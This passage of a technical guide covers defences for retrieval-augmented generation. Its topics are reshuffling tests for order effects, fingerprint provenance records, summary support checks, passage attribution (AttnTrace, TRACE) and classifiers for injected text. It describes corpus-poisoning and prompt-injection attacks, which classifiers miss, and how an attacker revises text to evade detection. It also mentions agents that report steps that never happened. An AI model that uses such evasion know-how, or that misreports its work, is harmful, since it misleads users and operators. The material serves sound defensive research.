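5. Compare the disagreement between different orders with the disagreement between repeated runs of the same order.

A simple measure is

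disagreement = (pairs of runs with different answers) / (all pairs of runs)

The order effect is the disagreement across orders minus the disagreement within one order. Passages A, B and D in the Eiffel Tower example have only six orders, so the operator can run them all. If four orders give Paris and two give Madrid, 8 of the 15 pairs of answers differ, or 53%. If six runs of the original order all give Paris, the order effect is 53 percentage points. If one of those six runs gives Madrid instead, the disagreement within that order is 33%, and the remaining 20 points could easily be chance.

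### Why the same order needs several runs

The temperature setting controls how randomly a model picks each token. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that, in theory, a temperature of zero makes a model pick the most likely token every time. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that hardware effects can still change the output, and that GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature. In that study, three identical runs of GPT-5 all had success rates close to 96%, yet the number of valid results varied for 10 of the 43 requirements.

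*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this variation in models' token probabilities. It was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A model that gives Paris and Madrid similar probabilities may therefore switch between them through random variation alone, so a single changed answer is weak evidence of an order effect.

Suppose ten runs of the original order all give Paris, while three of ten shuffled orders give Madrid. If order had no effect, all three Madrid answers would still fall among the shuffled runs about 11% of the time. A better check is to pick one shuffled order that gave Madrid, then run it and the original order five more times each. If the shuffled order gives Madrid every time and the original gives Paris every time, the probability of that split by chance is 1 in 252.

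Long answers are harder to compare. In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues first searched short answers for the expected wording. If it was missing, three language models voted on whether the meaning matched. A live question has no expected answer, so a judge would have to compare the answers with each other. Using the same judge on the repeated runs at least shows how much disagreement the judge's own errors create.

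### How many orders to try

If a share f of all possible orders changes the answer, the probability that m randomly chosen orders all miss the effect is

(1 − f)^m

Five passages have 120 possible orders. If 24 of them, or one in five, change the answer, a test of five random orders misses the effect 33% of the time and a test of ten misses it 11% of the time. Drawing orders without repeats lowers these figures to 32% and 10%.

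| Share of orders that change the answer | Missed by 5 orders | Missed by 10 orders | Missed by 20 orders | Orders needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 3% | 0.1% | Almost never | 5 |
| One in five | 33% | 11% | 1% | 14 |
| One in ten | 59% | 35% | 12% | 29 |
| One in twenty | 77% | 60% | 36% | 59 |

If only one of the 120 possible orders of five passages changes the answer, a test of ten different orders chosen at random will miss it 92% of the time. Testing a few random orders can therefore reveal a weakness that appears in many orders, but it can't rule out a rare bad order that an attacker could find by testing them all. Zhang and colleagues ran all 120 orders in their experiments, but they call generating a full answer for every order prohibitively expensive at scale.

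Some effects are easier to catch with rotations than with random orders. A rotation moves the first passage to the end and shifts the others forward. With five passages, the five rotations put every passage in every position once. If the answer changes whenever B comes last, rotations will always catch it. Five random orders will miss it about a third of the time, because B comes last in only one order out of five. But rotations keep most neighbors together, so they can miss an effect that depends on which passage comes directly before another. A sensible compromise is to run the rotations first and use random orders for the remaining runs.

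Cao and colleagues tested only the retriever's order, its reverse and a reranked order. Their score for each question and list length is 1 − 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the model's results across the three orders. All eleven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged above 75%. On questions scored only as right or wrong, any disagreement among the three orders lowers the score from 1 to about 0.06, so an average of 75% would mean that the results differed in roughly 27% of cases. The score also doesn't register a switch from one wrong answer to another, and it doesn't subtract the variation between identical runs. That variation matters most for long answers, which had the lowest robustness and which Cao and colleagues say vary a lot even when the order stays the same.

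Their results also suggest testing with the settings that users get. Turning off reasoning made the Qwen and GPT models less robust, even on simple questions. Claude models did better when the documents arrived in a tool result instead of in the user's message.

### Finding the passage responsible

When two orders give different answers, the operator can turn one order into the other by swapping neighboring passages, one pair at a time. At least one swap must change the answer, and the two passages in that swap are the ones to examine. Any two orders of five passages are at most ten such swaps apart. The operator can find a swap that changes the answer in at most four tests by trying the order halfway along, then repeatedly halving the stretch whose two ends give different answers. Each test may need repeated runs.

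Suppose A, D, B gives Madrid and the reverse order, B, D, A, gives Paris. The first swap turns A, D, B into A, B, D, and the answer becomes Paris. The cause could be that B lost the last place or that D gained it, and running the other orders can show which. If D, A, B also gives Madrid and every order that ends in A or D gives Paris, then the false passage, B, changes the answer only when it comes last. As a final check, the operator can remove B and see whether Madrid disappears from the answers.

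### Testing the reranker separately

To check whether the reranker drops a true passage because of its position in the retriever's list, the operator shuffles the full list, reranks each version several times, and compares which passages make the top k. Shuffling only the passages left after the cutoff can't show this, and the generator's result doesn't predict the reranker's. Yin and colleagues found that the two steps favored opposite positions even when the same model performed both. A pointwise reranker doesn't need this check because it scores each passage alone.

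Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, used shuffled lists to locate a reranker's positional bias. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lists of 20 passages and recorded how often each model reversed the order of two passages, for each pair of starting positions. Without positional bias, the rate would be about the same for every pair. GPT-3.5 reversed pairs in the middle of the list more often than pairs at the ends, while GPT-4 reversed pairs near the end more often than pairs near the start.

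### A changed answer is not proof of manipulation

A positive result shows that the answer depends on the order of the passages, but doesn't show that anyone manipulated them. In Cuconasu and colleagues' Olympics example, moving one passage changed the answer even though nobody had planted a false claim.

Order effects that involve no manipulation could easily outnumber attacks. Suppose one question in 1,000 involves a planted passage, and the test flags every such question along with 20% of the ordinary ones. Only about one flag in 200 would point to an attack. So a flag is less useful as evidence of an attack than as a reason to show the traveler both answers, or to have the assistant check further before it books a hotel in Madrid.

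A negative result doesn't show that the passages are reliable either. If an intruder has changed all three passages to say Madrid, the model answers Madrid in every order and the test finds no disagreement. A single false passage can also determine the answer in every order if it is persuasive enough, so the test may be more likely to catch a weak attack than a strong one. The test also can't detect the loss of a true passage that fell below the cutoff, because every run uses the same remaining passages.

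Reshuffling can also fail when a rewriter processes the passages first. If a summarizer has turned A, B and D into one sentence about Madrid, the operator has nothing left to reorder before the generator runs. The operator would have to shuffle the passages before the summarizer and run both steps again. This is worth trying because some summarizers favor evidence that comes early, but it would still miss a summarizer that writes "Madrid" whatever the order.

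### Combining rankings from shuffled lists

The same extra runs can also reduce the dependence on order. Tang and colleagues' method, permutation self-consistency, appeared in 2023 and is one of the older approaches. It shuffles the reranker's input many times, collects a ranking from each run, and finds the ranking that is closest to all of them. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of passages that they put in opposite order, and the combined ranking is

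σ* = argmin_σ Σ_i d(σ_i, σ)

where the σ_i are the rankings from the separate runs. For example, if three runs return A, B, D, then B, A, D, then A, D, B, the combined ranking is A, B, D. It differs from each of the other two by one pair, for a total distance of 2.

With 20 shuffled runs on the top 20 keyword-search results, GPT-4's nDCG@10 rose from 60.9 to 64.9 on one test set and from 57.8 to 62.5 on another. Across the reranking tests, the method beat the best of three ordinary runs in 13 of 16 comparisons. It slightly lowered the scores of RankVicuna, a reranker already trained on shuffled lists, when the passages came from a stronger retriever. On average, five runs gave about two thirds of the benefit of 20. The runs can happen at the same time, so the user needn't wait much longer, but the operator pays for every call.

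Tang and colleagues prove that the combined ranking approaches the true one if the remaining errors are random. A prompt injection that pushes B to the top in every order isn't a random error, so combining the rankings would keep B there.

### Models that ignore order

An operator can also combine the final answers by majority vote, but a vote over every order of five passages takes 120 runs. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) avoids these repeated runs by changing the model so that order can't affect its answer. It removes the causal mask from the prompt and changes the positional encodings so that every item in a set has the same starting position.

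Shared position numbers aren't enough on their own, because the model could mix up words from different items. With the statements "The encyclopedia says Paris" and "The blog says Madrid", "encyclopedia" and "blog" would have similar positions, as would "Paris" and "Madrid", so the model could match a source with the wrong city. Set-LLM therefore blocks attention between the items, while the rest of the prompt can still attend to all of them.

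Egressy and Stühmer tested the design on multiple-choice questions, shuffling the answer options instead of passages. They counted a question as correct in the worst order only if the model answered it correctly in every order they tried. The gap between the average and worst-order scores therefore measures worst-case sensitivity to order. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Gemma 2B after the same training, with and without the changes.

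| Test set | Ordinary model, average order | Ordinary model, worst order | Ordinary model, majority vote | Set-LLM, any order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 84.0 | 77.3 | 84.2 | 85.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.3 | 26.9 | 60.2 | 65.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.9 | 68.5 | 78.7 | 80.2 |
| SIQA | 74.3 | 64.0 | 75.4 | 76.2 |

Across five models and four test sets, Set-LLM beat the ordinary model's average score across orders in 18 of 20 comparisons and the majority vote in 16. It needs only one run per question, but the operator must be able to modify and retrain the model, which rules out most commercial services. Training took one to four hours on a single graphics processor for each model and test set. The evaluation also needed 32-bit arithmetic, because rounding differences could otherwise bring back an order effect. This is slower than the lower-precision arithmetic most systems use.

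The published NeurIPS version of the Set-LLM paper lists multi-document tasks as a possible use, but its experiments don't show how well Set-LLM works with retrieved passages. Set-LLM would also discard the information in a good ranking. With Set-LLM, a false passage that misled the model would do so in every order, so reshuffling the passages wouldn't reveal the problem.

*ReFilter* (2026) uses a milder method that learns how much weight to give each token in the retrieved text. Its accuracy fell less than that of standard RAG when the researchers shuffled the passages, although the method doesn't guarantee the same answer for every order.

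### Answering from each passage separately

If the model reads only one passage at a time, the passages have no order within the prompt. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* to build RobustRAG, mainly to limit the influence of planted passages. In one version, the model answers from each passage alone, and software counts how many answers contain each keyword. The model then writes a final answer from an alphabetical list of only the common keywords, without seeing the passages again.

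The threshold for a common keyword in short answers is

min(0.2n, 3)

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". With ten such answers the threshold is 2, so a city named only once disappears. In the Eiffel Tower example only A, B and D answer the question, which makes the threshold 0.6. Both cities would survive, and the final prompt would list Madrid and Paris without showing that Paris had twice as many votes. The filter can remove a lone false answer only when at least six passages produce an answer.

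Xiang and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions about recent events, with ten passages each. With Mistral 7B, accuracy on clean passages was 71%, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. When one passage contained a planted falsehood, the method cut the attack's success rate from 80% to 15% and raised accuracy from 16% to 72%. They also proved that the answer would stay correct for 38% of the questions no matter what an attacker wrote in one inserted passage. The simplest version of the proof uses a majority vote. If the remaining true passages give Paris a lead of more than one vote, one false passage can't overturn it.

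The proof covered no questions once half of the passages were malicious. RobustRAG also took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG and lost more quality on longer texts. In a biography-writing test, Mistral's score on clean passages fell from 78.4 to 64.8 with keyword counting. Xiang and colleagues didn't test questions that require combining facts from several passages, which is difficult when the model reads them separately. Larger groups of passages improve quality but bring back order effects within each group.

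*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) argues that counting keywords discards too much information. Its method also gets an answer from each passage, but then uses a second model to find contradictions between the answers. It keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another and gives that set to the generator. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages. With A, B and D, it would keep A and D. With only A and B, it would keep whichever ranked higher, so someone who could move B to the top could still make the method choose B.

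Shen and colleagues report that their method resists attacks better than earlier methods and is highly accurate on clean passages, including for long answers. Their main proof assumes that at most a fifth of the passages are malicious, that the contradiction detector rarely makes mistakes, and that the list is long enough. The method requires one generator call per passage, a comparison of every pair of answers, and a final call.

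*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) needs only one generator call. A separate model reads the question alone and then with each passage, and software measures how each passage changes that model's internal state. The software removes outliers and sorts the remaining passages by how close they are to the majority, so the retriever's order has no direct effect on the final prompt. Quan and colleagues report consistently low attack success rates and competitive accuracy. But the method assumes that false passages are in the minority and that they change the internal state differently from true ones. Several copies of the travel blog could put false passages in the majority, and a true passage with an unusual but important fact could be removed as an outlier.

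### Choosing an order by mutual information

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Pointwise Mutual Information as a Performance Gauge for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, propose a cheaper way to choose among orders. Their NAACL paper measures how much more likely the question becomes when the model has read the passages in a particular order:

PMI(q, c) = log [p(q | c) / p(q)]

Here q is the question and c is the text of the passages in a given order. Software can calculate this value before the model answers, without knowing the correct answer. Since p(q) is the same for every order, the choice of order depends only on p(q | c).

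One method scores each rotation of the list and uses the highest-scoring one. The other uses the scores to guess which passage contains the answer and puts that passage first. The table shows accuracy on 500 questions. Each question had 20 passages, exactly one of which contained the answer.

| Model | Average of shuffled orders | Highest-scoring rotation | Likely answer passage first | Actual answer passage first |
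|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 62.9% | 65.2% | 65.7% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.7% | 51.3% | 51.4% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 61.5% | 63.3% | 63.6% | 66.4% |

On questions that need long explanations, the gains were less than one percentage point. A higher score also does not always mean higher accuracy. In a test with 30 passages, Llama 3 8B Instruct answered 64.4% of questions correctly when the answer passage was in the highest-scoring position and 65.1% when it was in the lowest-scoring one.

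Scoring the orders added 0.8 or 2 seconds to an answer that took about 10 seconds. The methods require the model's probabilities for the text of the question, so Liu and colleagues could test them only on open models. The methods also don't remove order dependence, because a search through five rotations covers only 5 of the 120 possible orders, and a different starting order gives a different five.

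This score, like the retriever's, doesn't measure truth, so ordering the passages by it could put either A or B in the best position.

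## Detecting altered or steering text

Reshuffling the passages can't expose a false claim if the model gives the same answer in every order. An operator can also log each passage as it moves through the workflow, compare rewritten text with its sources, trace which passages influence an answer, or run a classifier to look for injected text, but none of these methods establishes whether a claim is true.

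### A fingerprint at each stage

A hash function turns a text into a short fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, but changing a single character produces a different one. An operator can store a passage's fingerprint when the passage first enters the collection, then recompute it after retrieval and again from the passage as it appears in the final prompt.

Suppose an operator does this for A, B and D in the Eiffel Tower example, and all three name Madrid by the time they reach the prompt. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

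| Passage | At ingestion | After retrieval | In the final prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (encyclopedia) | 4f1c | 4f1c | 9b27 |
| B (travel blog) | c803 | c803 | c803 |
| D (history site) | 71ae | d052 | d052 |

A's fingerprint changed after retrieval, so a postprocessor or the prompt assembly altered the text. D's changed earlier, which points to the stored copy or the retriever. B's fingerprint never changed. The blog's sentence was already false when it entered the collection, which fingerprints can't detect. Taking a fingerprint after every postprocessor would show which step altered A.

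The operator should compute each fingerprint from the text, source name and date together, because a fingerprint of the text alone wouldn't change if a step swapped the source names on A and B. The record also has to list which passages entered and left each step, and in what order, because the fingerprint wouldn't show that a step had dropped or reordered passages. The software that Cui and Liu (2026) describe in *Needle-in-RAG* keeps much of this information by logging the ranked results, the passages that reached the prompt, the full prompt, and each passage's position in it. Such a log is part of a provenance record, a stored trace of where a passage came from and what was done to it. The steps under inspection shouldn't be able to edit the record, or an intruder could replace the old fingerprint along with the text.

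A plain fingerprint cannot distinguish legitimate rewriting from tampering, because a summary never matches any of its source passages, whether it is faithful or false. Some rewriters still allow an exact check. LlamaIndex's sentence-window step follows fixed rules, so the operator can run it again on the stored input and compare the results. If a rewriter only copies sentences, software can search for each one in the original. A language model's summary may differ from one run to the next, and checking it requires comparing its meaning with the source's.

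### Finding and removing everything from one source

*RAGtrap* (Kapelinski and Kreutz, 2026) uses fingerprints for recovery after somebody has identified a bad passage or source. When a passage is ingested, the software stores a signed record of the passage's address, supplier and fingerprint, the time, and the results of any scans. The signature reveals later edits to the record. Each record takes up 575 bytes, so records for a million passages take up 575 megabytes.

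RAGtrap takes 79 microseconds to look up a suspect passage's fingerprint and return the supplier. Two other methods, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, use a language model to judge whether a passage is malicious. On the same computer, RAGForensics took 1.7 seconds per passage and RAGOrigin took 65 milliseconds. The speed comparison isn't fair, because unlike RAGtrap, those methods can pick out malicious passages without any earlier records.

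The lookup needs an exact match, so any edit to a passage breaks it. It traced 99% of 500 malicious passages when their text was unchanged, 69% when the researchers gave each passage a 30% chance of being rewritten, and 50% when that chance was 50%. These results follow almost directly from the design. Operators can avoid most of the failures by logging each passage's identifier and looking up the stored copy instead of the text in an answer or a rewritten prompt. The lookup also failed for five unchanged passages because the software gives no answer when the same text is on record under two suppliers.

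Once the operator knows that a supplier is compromised, they can use the same records to delete everything it contributed. Kapelinski and Kreutz tested this on 206 documents with three planted passages in each. Deleting by supplier removed all 618 malicious passages and nothing else, while deleting every affected document also removed 672 harmless passages. Deleting by supplier was bound to get a perfect score because the researchers had assigned all the planted passages to a single attacker. If someone had posted the Madrid claim on several unrelated sites, the operator would have to identify each site separately.

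### Comparing a summary with its sources

The operator can check whether the sources support each claim in text written by a language model. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) does this for workflows with several rewriting steps, and also identifies the step where an unsupported claim probably entered.

Suppose all the passages name Paris, but a summarizer writes "Madrid" and the generator repeats it. VeriTrail's software splits the answer into claims and works backward:

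1. It compares the claim that the tower is in Madrid with the text the generator read. The summary supports it.
2. It compares the claim with the passages the summarizer read. They don't support it.
3. The claim last had support in the summary, so the software blames the summarizer.

If the summary had said "Paris", the claim would have failed from the first comparison onward, and the software would have attributed the error to the generator. At each comparison, a language model picks the relevant sentences by number, and the software discards any number that doesn't exist, so the model can't invent a supporting sentence. It can still overlook or misread a real one.

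Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on 734 claims from book summaries and 560 claims from answers about news articles. On both sets, it detected unsupported claims better than the methods they compared it with. They didn't check every claim against every intermediate text because one of the workflows had produced more than 100,000 of these texts.

*Beyond Final Answers* (2026) proposes a wider standard for workflows with several agents, under which an agent also fails if it skips a required step, reports a step that never happened, or acts outside its assigned role. So a reranker that corrected "Madrid" to "Paris" would still fail, because its job is to order passages, not edit them.

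A support check, like the verifiers that Li and colleagues tested, accepts a false claim if the sources support it. When the sources disagree, as A and B do, VeriTrail can return "inconclusive", which is more useful than accepting whichever passage matches the summary.

Omissions are harder to catch because each claim left in the summary may still have a source. For example, a summary might repeat B and leave out A, or drop the words "according to a travel blog". A strict support check should still reject a summary that drops the word "replica" from passage E and so puts the tower in Las Vegas. To find the other omissions, the check has to list the claims, conditions and names in the sources and then look for each one in the summary.

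That reverse check would raise many alerts because summaries leave out details by design. Even the best rewriter in Man and colleagues' tests lost a necessary condition in about 15% of cases. An operator would probably have to limit the check to details that could change the traveler's decision, such as cities, prices, deadlines and disagreements between sources.

### Removing passages to find the cause

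When an answer looks wrong, an operator can remove each passage in turn and see whether the answer changes. If the model's probabilities are available, the effect of passage d on answer y is

influence(d) = p(y | all passages) − p(y | all passages except d)

This works if B is the only passage that names Madrid. But suppose the prompt contains three copies of B, and the model gives "Madrid" a probability of 98% with all three and 97% with any two. Each copy then has an influence of one percentage point, although the three copies together determine the answer.

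In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured this problem on three sets of questions. They planted five false passages per question, retrieved 50 passages, and had each method pick the five most responsible for the answer. Random guessing would get about 10% right. The table shows the share of picked passages that were malicious when Llama 3.1 8B generated the answers.

| Method | Correctly named | Seconds per answer |
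|---|---|---|
| Remove one passage at a time | 24–34% | 19–33 |
| Give the model one passage at a time | 74–87% | About 2 |
| Ask the model to cite its sources | 61–74% | Under 1 |
| Average over many combinations (Shapley values) | 71–82% | 108–152 |
| TracLLM | 78–89% | 96–144 |
| AttnTrace | 89–96% | 6–9 |

Testing each passage alone avoids the problem of copies, but it can miss passages that work together. For example, one passage might state the false claim while another contains an instruction to trust that source. In tests with such pairs, AttnTrace found 99% of the malicious passages and TracLLM found 91%.

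AttnTrace scores each passage's importance using the model's attention weights. Passages that support the same answer split the attention, so each one scores lower. AttnTrace therefore scores the passages in 30 random selections, each containing 40% of the passages, and averages the results. Within each passage, it counts only the five tokens with the most attention, because the rest are mostly noise.

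Commercial models don't reveal their attention weights, but AttnTrace can use an open model's weights instead. Wang and colleagues used it with Llama 3.1 8B to trace GPT-5's answers, then removed the five passages it identified. The attack's success rate fell from 42% to 4%, the same as with no attack. Each question in that test had three malicious passages, so removing five also removed at least two harmless ones.

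Cui and Liu's method looks for the words in a passage responsible for a wrong answer, and it needs only to rerun the generator. It first masks the wrong answer in the highest-ranked passage that contains it. If the generator still gives that answer, the method masks whole passages, then sentences, then phrases, and finally tries to shorten the phrase. Each round tests at most five passages, five sentences and twelve phrases.

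The score measures the result's overlap with the planted text, where 1 is a perfect match. The averages for five attacks ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on one set of questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on another. However, the scores cover the words that stated the wrong answer, which the software finds by text matching where it can, and not the words it found through masking. They are therefore less informative about attacks that don't state the answer openly. The method also has little to analyze when a model declines to answer, and a refusal is only a weak sign of tampering. GPT-5-mini declined in 88% to 97% of the attacked cases.

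Any removal test needs a control, because taking out a passage also shortens the prompt and shifts the passages after it. Wang and colleagues suspect that changes in length distort the scores of removal-based methods. Masking an unrelated passage of the same length gives a fairer comparison, much like the placebo that Li and colleagues used for rewritten text. As with reshuffling, if a rewriter processes the passages before the model answers, the operator has to remove or mask the passage before the rewriting step and then run the rewriter again.

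An influential passage can also be true. If the assistant correctly answers "Paris", the most influential passage may well be the one from the encyclopedia. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, therefore classes tracing as something operators do after they see a bad output.

### Tracing before the model answers

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, introduced TRACE, a tracing method that doesn't require knowing the wrong answer in advance. It looks for words that are unusually influential in several retrieved passages at once. It measures a token's influence by how strongly a small change to the token's vector would affect the probability of the stock phrase "Yes, the answer is:".

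influence(x_i) = ‖∇_{x_i} log P(y | x)‖₂

The software takes the five most influential tokens from each passage, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. It joins neighboring tokens into phrases and keeps those that recur in enough passages. In a second round, it replaces the stock phrase with each of these candidates and measures influence again. If the same influential words still recur across passages, it raises an alert.

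With five passages per question and a balanced setting, TRACE flagged 88% of the poisoned passage sets and 13% of the clean ones, averaged over three small models and three question datasets. It also identified part of the attacker's intended answer in 81% of the poisoned sets. The scores are sensitive to noise, as counting punctuation raised the false-alarm rate to 73%. A looser setting caught 95% to 100% of the poisoned sets and took 1 to 9 seconds per question, while RAGForensics caught 85% to 99% and took 5 to 17 seconds.

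The test favored TRACE because the attack planted five documents for each question, enough to fill all five retrieved results. TRACE may miss a single false passage, a case that Chen and colleagues say is outside the scope of their tests. It can also mistake agreement among accurate passages for an attack. If several reliable sites say that the tower is in Paris, TRACE could flag "Paris". The false-alarm rate rose from 13% to 39% on 17 questions for which at least three clean passages supported the correct answer. TRACE also requires the model's gradients, so an operator can't run it directly on most commercial models.

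### Classifiers that flag injected text

A classifier estimates whether a document contains an attack. It doesn't require a wrong answer from the generator or access to the generator's internals, so an operator can scan documents before adding them to the collection.

Yin and colleagues tested three existing classifiers on the seven product-promotion attacks from their end-to-end experiments. They also trained a new version of the smallest one, Prompt Guard 2, on attacked and clean product descriptions from 104 queries. The table shows F1 for each attack, this time calculated from alerts instead of words. Here, P is the share of flagged documents that contain an attack, and R is the share of attacked documents that the classifier flags. All columns except the last use equal numbers of attacked and clean documents.

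| Attack text | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard | Prompt Guard 2 | Retrained version | Retrained, one attacked in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Reason | 11.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 85.2 |
| CORE-Review | 11.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 98.1 | 84.4 |
| TAP | 19.7 | 42.3 | 0.0 | 95.4 | 78.9 |
| Fixed override text | 21.0 | 1.5 | 95.6 | 98.6 | 79.2 |
| RAF (gradients) | 21.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 90.4 | 76.2 |
| SRP (gradients) | 25.7 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 98.4 | 82.6 |
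| STS (gradients) | 73.8 | 1.5 | 80.6 | 98.6 | 82.1 |

The existing classifiers almost completely missed the two CORE attacks, which were the most effective end to end. Prompt Guard 2 did well on the fixed override text, which openly gives the model instructions. The CORE text resembles a product review or a buying guide, so it contains little that a command detector would flag.

The retrained version averaged 96.9% on balanced data and 81.2% when about one document in ten contained an attack. Yin and colleagues conclude that these attacks are easy to detect, which holds for attacks whose style the operator already knows. They kept the training and test queries separate, but all seven attacks appeared in both sets, so the results don't show how well the classifier would recognize a type of attack it wasn't trained on.

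An attacker who can test text against a classifier can keep revising it until it passes. The revised text still has to rank well and steer the generator's answer, so avoiding detection may make the attack weaker. Similarly, TRACE is less sensitive when an attacker plants fewer documents, but Chen and colleagues expect such an attack to be less effective. It may still work, since attacks in Qian's tests often succeeded with one planted document per question.

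### Why most alerts can be false

The retrained classifier's lower score on the imbalanced data comes mainly from the larger number of clean documents. If a classifier flags a share r of attacked documents and a share f of clean ones, and there are n clean documents for each attacked one, then

share of alerts that are false = fn / (fn + r)

Take r = 98% and f = 2.7%, which is close to the retrained classifier's performance on balanced data.

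| Attacked to clean documents | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 2.7% |
| 1 to 9 | 19.9% |
| 1 to 9,999 | 99.6% |

The classifier is equally accurate in all three rows, but in the last row someone would have to read about 270 harmless documents to find one attack.

With about one attacked document for every nine clean ones, Yin and colleagues found that 29.2% of alerts were false, compared with the 19.9% the formula predicts. They attribute this to the imbalance and not to the classifier flagging too many clean documents. Both seem to have played a part, because the formula gives 29.2% only if the classifier flags roughly 4% of the clean documents, somewhat more than in the balanced test. The clean documents in the balanced test were also different. They were the original versions of the attacked products, while those in the other test were the products that appeared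 alongside the attacked ones.

TRACE has the same problem on a larger scale. If one question in 1,000 retrieved a poisoned set, its balanced setting would raise about 150 false alerts for each attack it caught. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend it only as a first screen. If a second check wrongly confirmed one false alert in 20, the classifier's 270 false alerts would shrink to about 14. That assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which they probably wouldn't if both responded to the same wording.

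Wang and colleagues first used AttnTrace to pick the three most influential pieces of text in a long prompt, then ran a prompt-injection detector on those alone. When the detector DataSentinel scanned whole prompts, it flagged every clean one. With AttnTrace, it flagged 6% of clean prompts but now missed up to 21% of attacks, depending on the attack type.

### Which method fits which cause

Integrity records are best suited to detecting an intruder who changes passages between the retriever and the prompt. If a step should leave text unchanged, any mismatch is an error or an intrusion, so harmless documents don't cause many false alerts. The operator needs a fingerprint of the text from before the intruder's step, another from just after it, and a record that the intruder can't edit. If a summarizer comes next, the operator must take the second fingerprint before it runs.

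The choice of detection method for an outsider's document depends on what the document contains. A classifier trained on similar attacks can catch instructions or sales text, and TRACE can catch several documents that push the same answer. The travel blog's one plain sentence about Madrid could get past both, and its fingerprint would match at every stage. The operator would probably find the sentence only after someone doubted the answer and the operator traced it to B. The operator could then use the provenance record to find whatever else the blog had supplied. Until then, the best protection is to compare the claim with a source the blog's owner doesn't control.

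The right check for a faulty processing step depends on what the step does. Fingerprints can expose a formatter that damages text, and support checks can expose a summarizer that invents a claim. Time weighting that leaves only B changes no words, so the operator has to look at the log of dropped passages. If the fault is in the order, the operator can use the reshuffling test. A faulty step doesn't adapt to the checks, so the operator can look for its errors before launch with questions whose answers are known.
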